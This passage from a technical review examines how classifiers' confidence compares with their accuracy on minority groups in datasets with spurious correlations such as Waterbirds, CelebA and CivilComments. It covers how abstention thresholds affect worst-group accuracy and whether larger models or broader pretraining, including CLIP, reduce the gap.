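| Worst Waterbirds group (*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*) | 70.7% | −20.7 to +29.3 | +24.3 |
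| Waterbirds on land (Sun and colleagues) | 80.6% | −30.6 to +19.4 | +14.4 |

The figures from Sun and colleagues come from a 2022 study of label shift that selected the model by average accuracy. A two-class classifier's confidence is always at least 50%, so on blond men at least 9.7 points of overconfidence remain at any temperature. The Waterbirds accuracies are all above 50%, so they do not prove overconfidence on their own. They also differ by 20 points between studies of standard training on the same dataset, so the gap inferred from an average confidence of 95% ranges from 14 to 35 points.

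The assumed mean confidence of 95% is reasonable for CelebA as a whole. Hansen and colleagues' uncorrected ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 94.5% and an average ECE of 0.8%, so its mean confidence was between 93.7% and 95.3%. Its confidence on blond men could be lower, because their hair indicates one label and their gender the other. If it were 75%, the gap for them would be 35 points instead of 55. For Waterbirds, 95% may be too low, since the estimate from Choi and colleagues' results implies about 99% on the minority groups.

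*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports 95.3% accuracy on CelebA when the four groups are weighted by their share of the training data, but 81.2% when they are weighted equally. A classifier with 95.3% confidence in every group would be calibrated on average under the training weights and overconfident by about 14 points under equal weights.

The lower bound for blond men is uncertain because the test set has only 180 of them. At 40.3% accuracy, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 47%, so the overconfidence that temperature scaling cannot remove could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. At 44.9% accuracy, the interval extends past 50%, so the lower bound could be zero.

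CelebA's label errors, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also mentions, add to the uncertainty. If 35 of the 180 men labeled "blond" were not blond and the classifier classified those 35 correctly, its accuracy on the remaining 145 would be 50%, not 40.3%, and the 9.7-point bound would fall to zero.

Label imbalance contributes to the gap along with gender. Yang and colleagues classify CelebA as having both label imbalance and a spurious correlation, and label imbalance makes a classifier more confident in the common label. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a network might be too confident in "not blond" for blond women as well as blond men. Comparing the gaps for these two groups in the same network would show how much gender adds.

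### Measured and inferred errors

The table gives ECE where a study measured it and the confidence gap where the figure is inferred, both in percentage points.

| Dataset and classifier | Group definition | Average error | Worst-group error | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training proportions, ResNet-50 (Choi and colleagues) | None | 3.4 | – | Measured |
| Waterbirds, balanced test set, ResNet-50 (Choi and colleagues) | Label and attribute | 15.1 | At least 15.1; 28 or more if all error is overconfidence | Average measured, worst group inferred |
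| Waterbirds, balanced test set, ensemble of five (Choi and colleagues) | Label and attribute | 14.9 | At least 14.9 | Average measured, worst group inferred |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land (Sun and colleagues) | Label and attribute | – | 14.4 at 95% confidence | Inferred |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 (Hansen and colleagues) | 18 attribute groups | 0.8 | 2.8 | Measured |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 with temperature scaling (Hansen and colleagues) | 18 attribute groups | 1.7 | 4.6 | Measured |
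| CelebA, ViT (Hansen and colleagues) | 18 attribute groups | 1.6 | 6.9 | Measured |
| CelebA, ViT with temperature scaling (Hansen and colleagues) | 18 attribute groups | 2.8 | 7.2 | Measured |
| CelebA, blond men (Sun and colleagues) | Label and attribute | – | At least 9.7 at any temperature; 54.7 at 95% confidence | Inferred |

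## What happens when low-confidence predictions are set aside

Classifiers are often set to answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold, leaving the other cases to a person. The share of cases a classifier answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should make the remaining answers more accurate. In experiments, average accuracy usually rises, but accuracy for minority groups rises less and sometimes falls.

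### Wrong level and wrong order

A miscalibrated classifier's confidence can still be useful for abstention if it is lower on errors than on correct predictions. Suppose a classifier reports 99% confidence for every correct prediction and 95% for every wrong one. It is badly miscalibrated on its errors, but a threshold of 97% removes them all. Good calibration does not guarantee that such a threshold exists. A program that always answers "landbird" with 77% confidence is nearly calibrated on Waterbirds, but no threshold separates its errors from its correct answers.

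When there are two labels, temperature scaling changes the confidence of predictions but not their order. At temperature T, a prediction with logit margin s has confidence 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)), which increases with s for every T. At 80% coverage, the classifier therefore labels the same photographs in the same way at every temperature, and its accuracy on each group stays the same.

Scaling does matter when a system keeps a fixed confidence threshold. With T = 2, keeping the threshold at 90% lets through exactly the same photographs as raising it to 98.8% without scaling, so the system answers fewer cases.

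*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on abstention in reasoning models, notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence when there are two options. With three or more, the ranking can change because confidence then depends on all the logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first input has higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare.

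One way to evaluate a classifier's confidence ranking is to measure its distance from an ideal order, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left their distance from the ideal order almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging can reorder the predictions.

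### Abstention on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets with known spurious correlations. They used standard training and measured accuracy on label-and-attribute groups.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | Rises, then falls |
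| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device | 5,467 of 112,100 | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | 2,446 of 269,038 | Moves both ways |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

CheXpert-device consists of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have fluid but no drain. These patients matter most clinically because they may be undiagnosed. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and the worst group consists of neutral pairs that contain such words.

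Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, so within that group the classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. Abstention therefore cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next-worst group's by more than three quarters.

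These experiments used softmax confidence. Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network ten times with a random tenth of the units in some layers switched off. Confidence is higher when the probability of the predicted label varies less between runs. This method can rank examples differently from softmax confidence, but the results were similar, though slightly worse. Worst-group accuracy fell more clearly on Waterbirds, and the gains on CheXpert-device were much smaller.

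Labeling errors in CelebA may explain part of the fall in accuracy on blond men. When an image is mislabeled, a correct prediction counts as wrong. Confident predictions of this kind are kept even at a high threshold, so they make up a growing share of the remaining predictions on blond men as the threshold rises.

### Comparing with abstention that ignores groups

A group's accuracy can improve even when the group gets less than its share of the benefit. Jones and colleagues measure this by comparing the classifier with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the classifier does, but draws them at random without regard to group. If the threshold removes 90% of all errors, the reference removes 90% of the errors in every group. Nobody could use the reference in practice, because it requires the true labels.

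The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Jones and colleagues also constructed a "Robin Hood" reference, which keeps the same totals but chooses the predictions to make the group accuracies as close as possible. Its worst-group accuracy was far higher than the first reference's, so the same average results could have come with much more equal accuracy across groups.

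### Why 50% accuracy is the dividing line

Jones and colleagues explain the direction of these changes with a signed margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. Its size reflects the confidence. (They use half the logit difference, but the factor makes no difference to the argument.) A confidence threshold removes the examples nearest zero on both sides. Let f be the density of the signed margin in a group, F its cumulative distribution and τ the threshold. Accuracy rises with the threshold as long as

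$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \;\ge\; \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

The left side is the rate at which raising the threshold removes wrong answers, as a fraction of the wrong answers that remain. The right side is the same rate for correct answers.

The theorem covers symmetric distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F bends downward everywhere to the left of the mean, so the tail shrinks proportionally faster the further out it goes. Normal distributions and equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread have this property. If the distribution is centred above zero, the wrong answers lie further out in the tail than the correct ones, so a rising threshold removes them faster. If it is centred below zero, a rising threshold removes the correct answers faster. Because the distribution is symmetric, its centre is above zero exactly when accuracy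 is above 50%. Abstention therefore steadily improves accuracy in groups that start above 50% and steadily reduces it in groups that start below.

For an invented example, take three groups whose signed logit margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 4 and means of −1, +1 and +8:

| Confidence threshold | Accuracy, mean −1 | Accuracy, mean +1 | Accuracy, mean +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
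| None | 40.1% | 59.9% | 97.7% |
| 88% | 36.1% | 63.9% | 99.3% |
| 98% | 31.8% | 68.2% | 99.8% |

Of 1,000 examples in the worst group, the classifier gets 401 right and 599 wrong. Setting aside predictions with confidence below 98% leaves 106 correct and 227 wrong answers, which removes 74% of the correct answers but only 62% of the wrong ones. If every correct answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, the classifier could have answered 401 examples without error. The remaining answers have confidence of at least 98% but are only 32% accurate, so they are overconfident by at least 66 percentage points on average.

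The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy starts below 50%. It doesn't determine how accuracy changes on Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst groups start above 50% but have distributions skewed by a longer tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that rising accuracy still rises if the distribution is skewed towards correct answers, and that falling accuracy still falls if it is skewed towards errors. They leave open what happens when a group starts above 50% with a skew towards errors, or below 50% with a skew towards correct answers. A long tail of confident errors could explain why accuracy first rises and then falls, since those errors remain after the threshold has removed the uncertain ones.

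A separate result shows why even a group with accuracy above 50% rarely does as well as the group-agnostic reference. The first predictions that a threshold removes have confidence near 50%, and about half of them are correct in any group. To match the reference, the worst group must have a higher density of these predictions than the other groups, by a factor at least as large as the ratio of their error rates. In the example, the middle group has 18 times the error rate of the best group but only 7 times the density of predictions near 50% confidence, so it does worse than the reference as soon as abstention begins.

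### A replication with vision-language models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on Waterbirds without training them on it. These models classify an image by how well it matches a written description of each class. One set of descriptions used the words "waterbird" and "landbird". A second set, which gave more accurate results, used the names of 200 bird species and combined the species scores into the two classes. The table gives error rates when confidence is measured as the margin between the two classes.

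| Model and descriptions | Worst-group error at 90% coverage | At 80% | At 70% | Overall error at 90% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, two classes | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, two classes | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP, two classes | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
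| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

(The coverages are targets, and the actual ones differ by up to about three points.)

Worst-group error rises in the three cases where it starts above 50% and falls in the three where it starts below, as the theorem would predict for symmetric margins. The same models appear among both the rising and the falling cases, so the difference comes from their accuracy with each set of descriptions rather than from the image encoder. Even where worst-group error falls, overall error falls proportionally faster. In five of the six cases, worst-group error at 80% coverage is also clearly higher than under the group-agnostic reference. For OpenAI CLIP with species names, it is 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the reference.

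The disadvantage did not appear on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. So Waterbirds may be an unusually hard case for abstention.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried reordering the predictions by using the largest logit as the confidence score instead of the margin. With species names, the margin had left the least-answered group 13 to 22 points below average coverage, and the largest logit reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points. But overall error rose by about two points, and worst-group error did not clearly change. On NICO++, error in the worst context rose by 5 to 7 points. Adding random noise to the scores can easily make coverage more even too, so more even coverage does not show that a score has become better at finding errors.

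### Abstention on CivilComments

Surana applied a confidence threshold to the DistilBERT toxicity classifier described above. The last four columns give each group's error rate minus the rate for comments that mention no identity, in percentage points.

| Coverage | Overall error | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
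| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstention almost closed the gap for comments that mention women or men. According to Surana, the error rate for comments that mention white people stayed at 14% or higher at every coverage level. But the table implies a rate of about 12% at 70% coverage, perhaps because one figure measures coverage within the group and the other measures it over all comments.

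Both figures are well above the group-agnostic reference. Going from 100% to 70% coverage removed 90% of all errors and 27% of all correct predictions. Removing the same fractions from a group with a 25% error rate gives the reference of 4.3%. Only 276 test comments mention white people, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If 70% of them remained and 14% of those were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 10% to 20%.

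Surana attributes the remaining errors to harmless comments with high toxicity scores, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons", which scored 0.91. Other figures in the paper suggest that such false alarms are a small share of these errors. The predictions removed between 80% and 70% coverage have an error rate of 4.8%, so if the classifier is about as well calibrated there as it is overall, the threshold at 70% coverage is around 95% confidence. Only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people scored above 0.9, so most of the remaining errors would have to be toxic comments that the classifier labeled harmless with high confidence.

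This also gives an estimate of the signed confidence gap, which the ECE could not provide. With confidence of at least 95% and accuracy of about 88%, the classifier would be overconfident by at least seven points on the comments it still answers in this group. That figure is inferred and assumes coverage in the table is measured over all comments.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Suppose 95% of cases in the invented example come from the group on which the classifier is most accurate (the majority) and 5% from the group on which it is least accurate (the minority). With a confidence threshold of 98%, the classifier answers 82% of cases, and its accuracy rises from 94.8% on all cases to 98.5% on those it answers. The person receives 16% of the majority's cases and 67% of the minority's. Only 6% of the classifier's errors on the majority remain in the automatic answers, compared with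 38% of its errors on the minority, so the minority's share of errors rises from 58% to 90%.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can magnify disparities because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In the example, this concentration explains why the person sees so many minority cases. But the classifier is confident about the errors that cause harm, so the person never sees them, however carefully they review the uncertain cases. Finding those errors requires also checking a sample of the confident answers.

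Separate thresholds for each group could limit the errors directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets the same maximum error rate for every group and notes that groups with structurally high error rates then receive fewer answers. In the example, a higher threshold only lowers accuracy for the least accurate group, so the system could meet a 10% limit for that group only by answering none of its cases. The system would also have to know which group each case belongs to, so it could not use separate thresholds for groups defined by label and attribute.

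## Whether larger models and broader pretraining close the gap

Studies of model size and pretraining mostly report worst-group accuracy, which can improve while calibration gets worse. Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence only if confidence rises by less than accuracy does. Suppose a network is 60% accurate and 80% confident on photographs of waterbirds on land, and so overconfident by 20 points. A larger network that is 70% accurate and 95% confident on the same photographs has better worst-group accuracy but is overconfident by 25 points.

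Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a large enough gain in accuracy settles the question. If a group has accuracy A and mean confidence c under the old classifier and accuracy A′ under the new one, the new gap is at most 1 − A′. This is smaller than the old gap, c − A, whenever

$$A' - A > 1 - c$$

To guarantee that a group's overconfidence falls, its accuracy must rise by more than its confidence could still rise. For a group with 95% confidence, any gain above 5 points is enough, but at 80% confidence the gain must exceed 20 points. Temperature scaling usually lowers confidence, so the required gain is larger after scaling.

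A short search of preprints found no study that varies model size and measures ECE on each label-and-attribute group. Hansen and colleagues measured ECE by attribute group for networks with and without pretraining, and one study of language models compared confidence with accuracy on misleading examples. The other studies below measured only worst-group accuracy or average ECE, so any conclusions about confidence gaps between groups are inferences from those results.

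### Larger models on the same training data

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while keeping the training data fixed. They used a reweighted loss that gives every group the same total weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. For CelebA, they increased the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they extracted features from the photographs with a fixed pretrained ResNet-18, applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections to those features, and fitted logistic regression to the projected features.

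| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Widest networks | 0% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 projections | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough projections for zero training error | 0% | 42.4% or more |

Average test error fell as the models grew. The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from both groups correctly.

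These accuracy results also bound the confidence gap. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so the width-1 CelebA network is overconfident by at most 25.6 points on any group. The widest networks misclassify more than 60% of blond men, so they are overconfident on that group by at least 10 points at any temperature. If their mean confidence on blond men is above 66%, they are more overconfident there than the width-1 network could be on any group.

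Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by memorisation. A model that can fit every training example has several ways to reach zero error, and they argue that training favours the one that requires memorising the fewest examples. They tested this on 3,000 synthetic examples, with the spurious attribute matching the label in 90% of them. The core and spurious features each had 100 dimensions centred on +1 or −1, with a noise variance of 100 for the core features and 1 for the spurious.

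A classifier that uses the shortcut has about 176 fewer examples to memorise than one that uses the core features. The sum of the 100 core dimensions has a signal equal to its standard deviation, so a classifier that uses only those dimensions gets 16% of examples wrong, or about 476. The sum of the spurious dimensions identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so a classifier that uses only those misclassifies just the 300 minority examples.

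In these simulations, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the error of the large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, a model using the shortcut would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and the large models did better than the small ones. Large models also did best when the spurious features contained only noise.

Reweighting helps little once a model can memorise its training examples, because an example with almost no loss has little influence on training, however large its weight. Memorised minority examples also stop counteracting the background's effect on the logits. Large models may therefore become both less accurate and more confident on the minority group, but the study did not record confidence.

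### Pretrained models of different sizes

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. The experiments used standard training on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks, and varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT. Larger pretrained models had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. Size made no difference on any dataset for models trained from scratch.

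The different training losses explain much of the disagreement. Sagawa and colleagues also tried standard training, and worst-group error was high at every model size. Pham and colleagues repeated the random-projection experiment on Waterbirds with standard training, and worst-group error fell at first, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 projections. Large models did badly under both losses, but reweighting had reduced the small models' error to 26.6%. Increasing model size removes this benefit, which standard training doesn't provide.

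The comparisons also make models larger in different ways. Adding random projections to a fixed ResNet-18 gives the classifier more capacity but no new information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 has its own features learned from ImageNet, which are probably better for telling birds apart. That would explain why size helped only the pretrained networks, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of better pretraining.

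On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error was about 18% lower than the ResNet-18's. Pham and colleagues do not say whether the 18% is in percentage points. If it is, the confidence gap must have shrunk unless the ResNet-18's mean confidence on that group was below 82%. Confidence that low is unlikely for a network trained until it fitted nearly all its training photographs.

The remaining error can be large. In Pham and colleagues' summary table, standard training reaches a worst-group accuracy of only 39.5% on Waterbirds, so that network is overconfident by at least 10.5 points at any temperature. That accuracy is far below the 60% to 81% in the studies cited earlier. The long training may be part of the reason, since they averaged the last ten epochs instead of selecting the epoch that did best on validation data.

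### Pretraining data and method

Yang and colleagues vary pretraining more widely in an appendix to their benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after standard training. For the third column, they selected the model using the validation set's group labels; for the last, they selected it by its accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Network | Pretraining | Selected with group labels | Selected without |
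|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, class labels | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, class labels | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, SimCLR | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, Barlow Twins | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, class labels | 51.2% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, class labels | 69.9% | 69.9% |
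| ViT-B | SWAG, hashtags | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 40.4% | 26.5% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, LAION-2B | 39.6% | 45.2% |

ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million images, ImageNet-21K has 14 million, and SWAG uses 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with their hashtags. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. OpenAI's version was trained on 400 million pairs, and the LAION-2B version on 2.3 billion.

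Switching the pretraining of a vision transformer (ViT-B) from ImageNet-1K to SWAG raised its worst-group accuracy from 51.2% to 82.7%. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, the SWAG model's mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 17.3 points on any group. Worst-group overconfidence therefore fell if the ImageNet-1K model's mean confidence on its worst group was above 68.5%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets seem to increase worst-group accuracy, but the CLIP results don't fit this conclusion. Both CLIP models were pretrained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains, yet after fine-tuning they did worse than the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-1K. The one pretrained on OpenAI's data has a worst-group accuracy of 26.5%, so it is overconfident on that group by at least 23.5 points at any temperature. The pretraining objective,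 or how well it suits this kind of fine-tuning, apparently matters more here than the amount of data.

The ResNet results are less clear than the ViT results. When group labels were used to select models, pretraining on more ImageNet data lowered worst-group accuracy by two points on Waterbirds and from 59.2% to 51.4% on the CheXpert chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues also report that pretraining with class labels mostly beats self-supervised pretraining, but on Waterbirds the better method depends on the network and the selection rule. Differences of a few points mean little, because the standard ResNet-50 in their main experiments had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs.

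More text did not help on CivilComments either. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and learned from a much larger collection of text, but its worst-group accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 65.6% for BERT. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 40% fewer parameters, reached 51.8%, and GPT-2, an early text generator, reached only 14.7%. GPT-2 is therefore overconfident by at least 35.3 points on its worst group. (These results use selection without group labels.)

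The benchmark reports ECE only by training method and as an average over the whole test set. With standard training, ECE is 12.9% on Waterbirds, 3.3% on CelebA and 8.1% on CivilComments. These figures all come from one standard network per type of data, so they don't show whether SWAG or CLIP pretraining changes calibration.

### Measured calibration with and without pretraining

Only Hansen and colleagues have measured calibration by group for both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, and the pretrained networks were not better calibrated. On CelebA, their pretrained ViT had twice the average ECE and about two and a half times the worst-group ECE of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. They made a similar comparison on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to detect tumors, with a DenseNet-121 as the network trained from scratch.

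| Network on Camelyon17 | Correction | Average ECE | Worst-group ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | None | 2.1% | 7.6% | 96.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | Temperature scaling | 2.5% | 4.6% | 97.3% |
| ViT, pretrained | Isotonic regression | 0.1% | 3.1% | 97.7% |
| DenseNet-121, from scratch | None | 0.6% | 4.7% | 97.4% |
| DenseNet-121, from scratch | Temperature scaling | 1.5% | 5.2% | 96.7% |
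| DenseNet-121, from scratch | Isotonic regression | 0.2% | 4.7% | 97.2% |

The 17 groups are five hospitals and 12 individual tissue slides. Some slides strongly predict the label. On one slide, 93% of the images show a tumor, compared with 0.2% on another. Hansen and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them, so these proportions are about the same in the training and test data. The groups also mix both labels. The results therefore do not show what would happen on slides where the pattern reversed.

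Without correction, the pretrained network is worse on both measures, as it was on CelebA. After isotonic regression, it has the lower worst-group ECE (3.1% against 4.7%), and the difference is about twice the standard deviation across runs. This suggests, as the CivilComments results did, that many groups shared much of the original error. On CelebA, the same correction left the two networks about equal.

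These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because a ViT also differs from a ResNet or DenseNet in architecture. The uncorrected ViTs were also less accurate than the other networks on both datasets. Pretraining and calibration error could be unrelated, and both ViTs could just be less well tuned to their tasks.

The text results provide little evidence about the effect of pretraining, because the two networks used different datasets and both had pretrained components. DistilBERT, the pretrained network, used CivilComments, and its results are given earlier. The other network, a ResNet-56, started from pretrained word vectors but was otherwise trained from scratch. It had an average ECE of 3.9% and a worst-group ECE of 9.4% on Amazon reviews, where the groups are reviews containing words such as "book", "garbage" or "incredible".

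### CLIP on Waterbirds without fine-tuning

As in the abstention experiments above, a CLIP model without fine-tuning compares each photograph with written class descriptions, multiplies the similarities by a scale learned in pretraining, and applies the softmax. The model was not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so it cannot have learned the correlation there. But it may have learned it from web photographs, where gulls and ducks also usually appear near water.

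*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports accuracy by group for four ViT versions of CLIP. (The "calibration" in its title refers to correcting predictions for context, and these results are accuracies.)

| CLIP version | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% |
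| Second | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% |
| Third | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| Fourth | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% |

All four versions rely on the background. Moving birds of the same class to the other background lowers accuracy by 21 to 54 points. At any temperature, the first version is overconfident by at least 15.4 points on landbirds on water, and the fourth is overconfident by at least 8.7 points on waterbirds on land.

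The worst group changes from one version to the next because zero-shot classification has no step that sets the balance between the two labels. The fourth version predicts "landbird" too often and misclassifies almost a third of the waterbirds even on water. A low worst-group accuracy can thus reflect a bias toward one label as well as the effect of the background. The wording of the descriptions also affects accuracy, as the lower error rates with species names showed.

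*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracies of about 36% for both a ViT and a ResNet version of CLIP. A projection meant to remove each photograph's background from the representation raised them to 55% and 75%, respectively. These gains support the view that the background causes many of the errors and that CLIP's features contain enough information about the bird to correct some of them.

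None of these results includes a calibration error, but the abstention results of Sahoo and colleagues give some information about confidence. With two-class descriptions, raising the margin threshold increased OpenAI's CLIP's error on the worst-group answers it accepted, so its errors in that group tended to have larger margins than its correct answers. When the largest logit served as the confidence score, this error fell slightly, from 52.5% at 90% coverage to 50.4% at 70%. A photograph's similarity to the best-matching description was thus a less misleading confidence score than the margin between the two descriptions.

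### Size and data in 194 vision-language models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models without fine-tuning. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and learned from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They were tested on CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite images of city and country cars. Each UrbanCars image has two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow, which combine with the car type to give eight groups.

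The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 would mean that the order by size matches the order by accuracy exactly.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On UrbanCars, model size correlated more strongly with accuracy on the easy images, in which both spurious attributes match the car (0.52), than on those in which neither does (0.16). The amount of training data correlated with accuracy about equally in both groups.

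Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within 11 series, each with shared training data, image resolution and model family. The larger models were better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but their worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars.

The 26 comparisons overlap because a series of four sizes contributes six pairs, so one unusual model can count several times. It is clearer to compare only the smallest and largest model of each series. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy changes by at most 5.5 points in either direction. On UrbanCars, the largest model does worse in all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 series, by 5 to 32 points. Among the other six series, four gain 6 to 8 points, one is unchanged and one loses 46. Size alone therefore has no consistent effect on worst-group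 accuracy, and there is no reason to expect it to close the confidence gap.

The evidence that better training data helps is stronger, but less uniform than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They compare models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, and attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars entirely to curation. But DFNDR-2B also adds information from other models to the training pairs, and the networks trained on it appear to come largely from one family, MobileCLIP2. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered and the same size, are more closely matched. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 62.0% for both, but on CelebA it is 81.1% with filtering and 52.7% without.

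On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is between 79% and 88% for every model in the 11 series, and the best of all 194 models reaches 89.2%. Earlier studies found 40% to 45% after standard training. Because mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, a model with 79% accuracy on blond men is overconfident on them by at most 21 points. This is a smaller gap than that of the trained network with 40.3% accuracy, unless that network's mean confidence on blond men was below about 61%. The best model is overconfident on any group by at most 10.8 points.

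Part of this improvement arises because the zero-shot models were not trained on CelebA, where 98% of the men are not blond, so they are less likely to underestimate the probability that a blond man is blond. Networks trained on CelebA reach an average accuracy of about 95% because the correlation also holds in the test set, and a model that does not use it is less accurate on ambiguous photographs. A zero-shot model could also be underconfident on the common groups, which worst-group accuracy would not reveal.

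### Average calibration of pretrained models

Average calibration has changed over time, but the change doesn't simply follow model size. Guo and colleagues found that the best image networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated. Hansen and colleagues contrast this with the 2021 study *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which the leading models were nearly perfectly calibrated on average, even when the test data differed from the training data.

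The reputation of zero-shot CLIP models for good calibration rests mostly on models trained on OpenAI's own data, according to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024). Across a wider set of CLIP models, calibration depended strongly on which data a model was trained on and how much. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all the test sets but also raised average calibration error.

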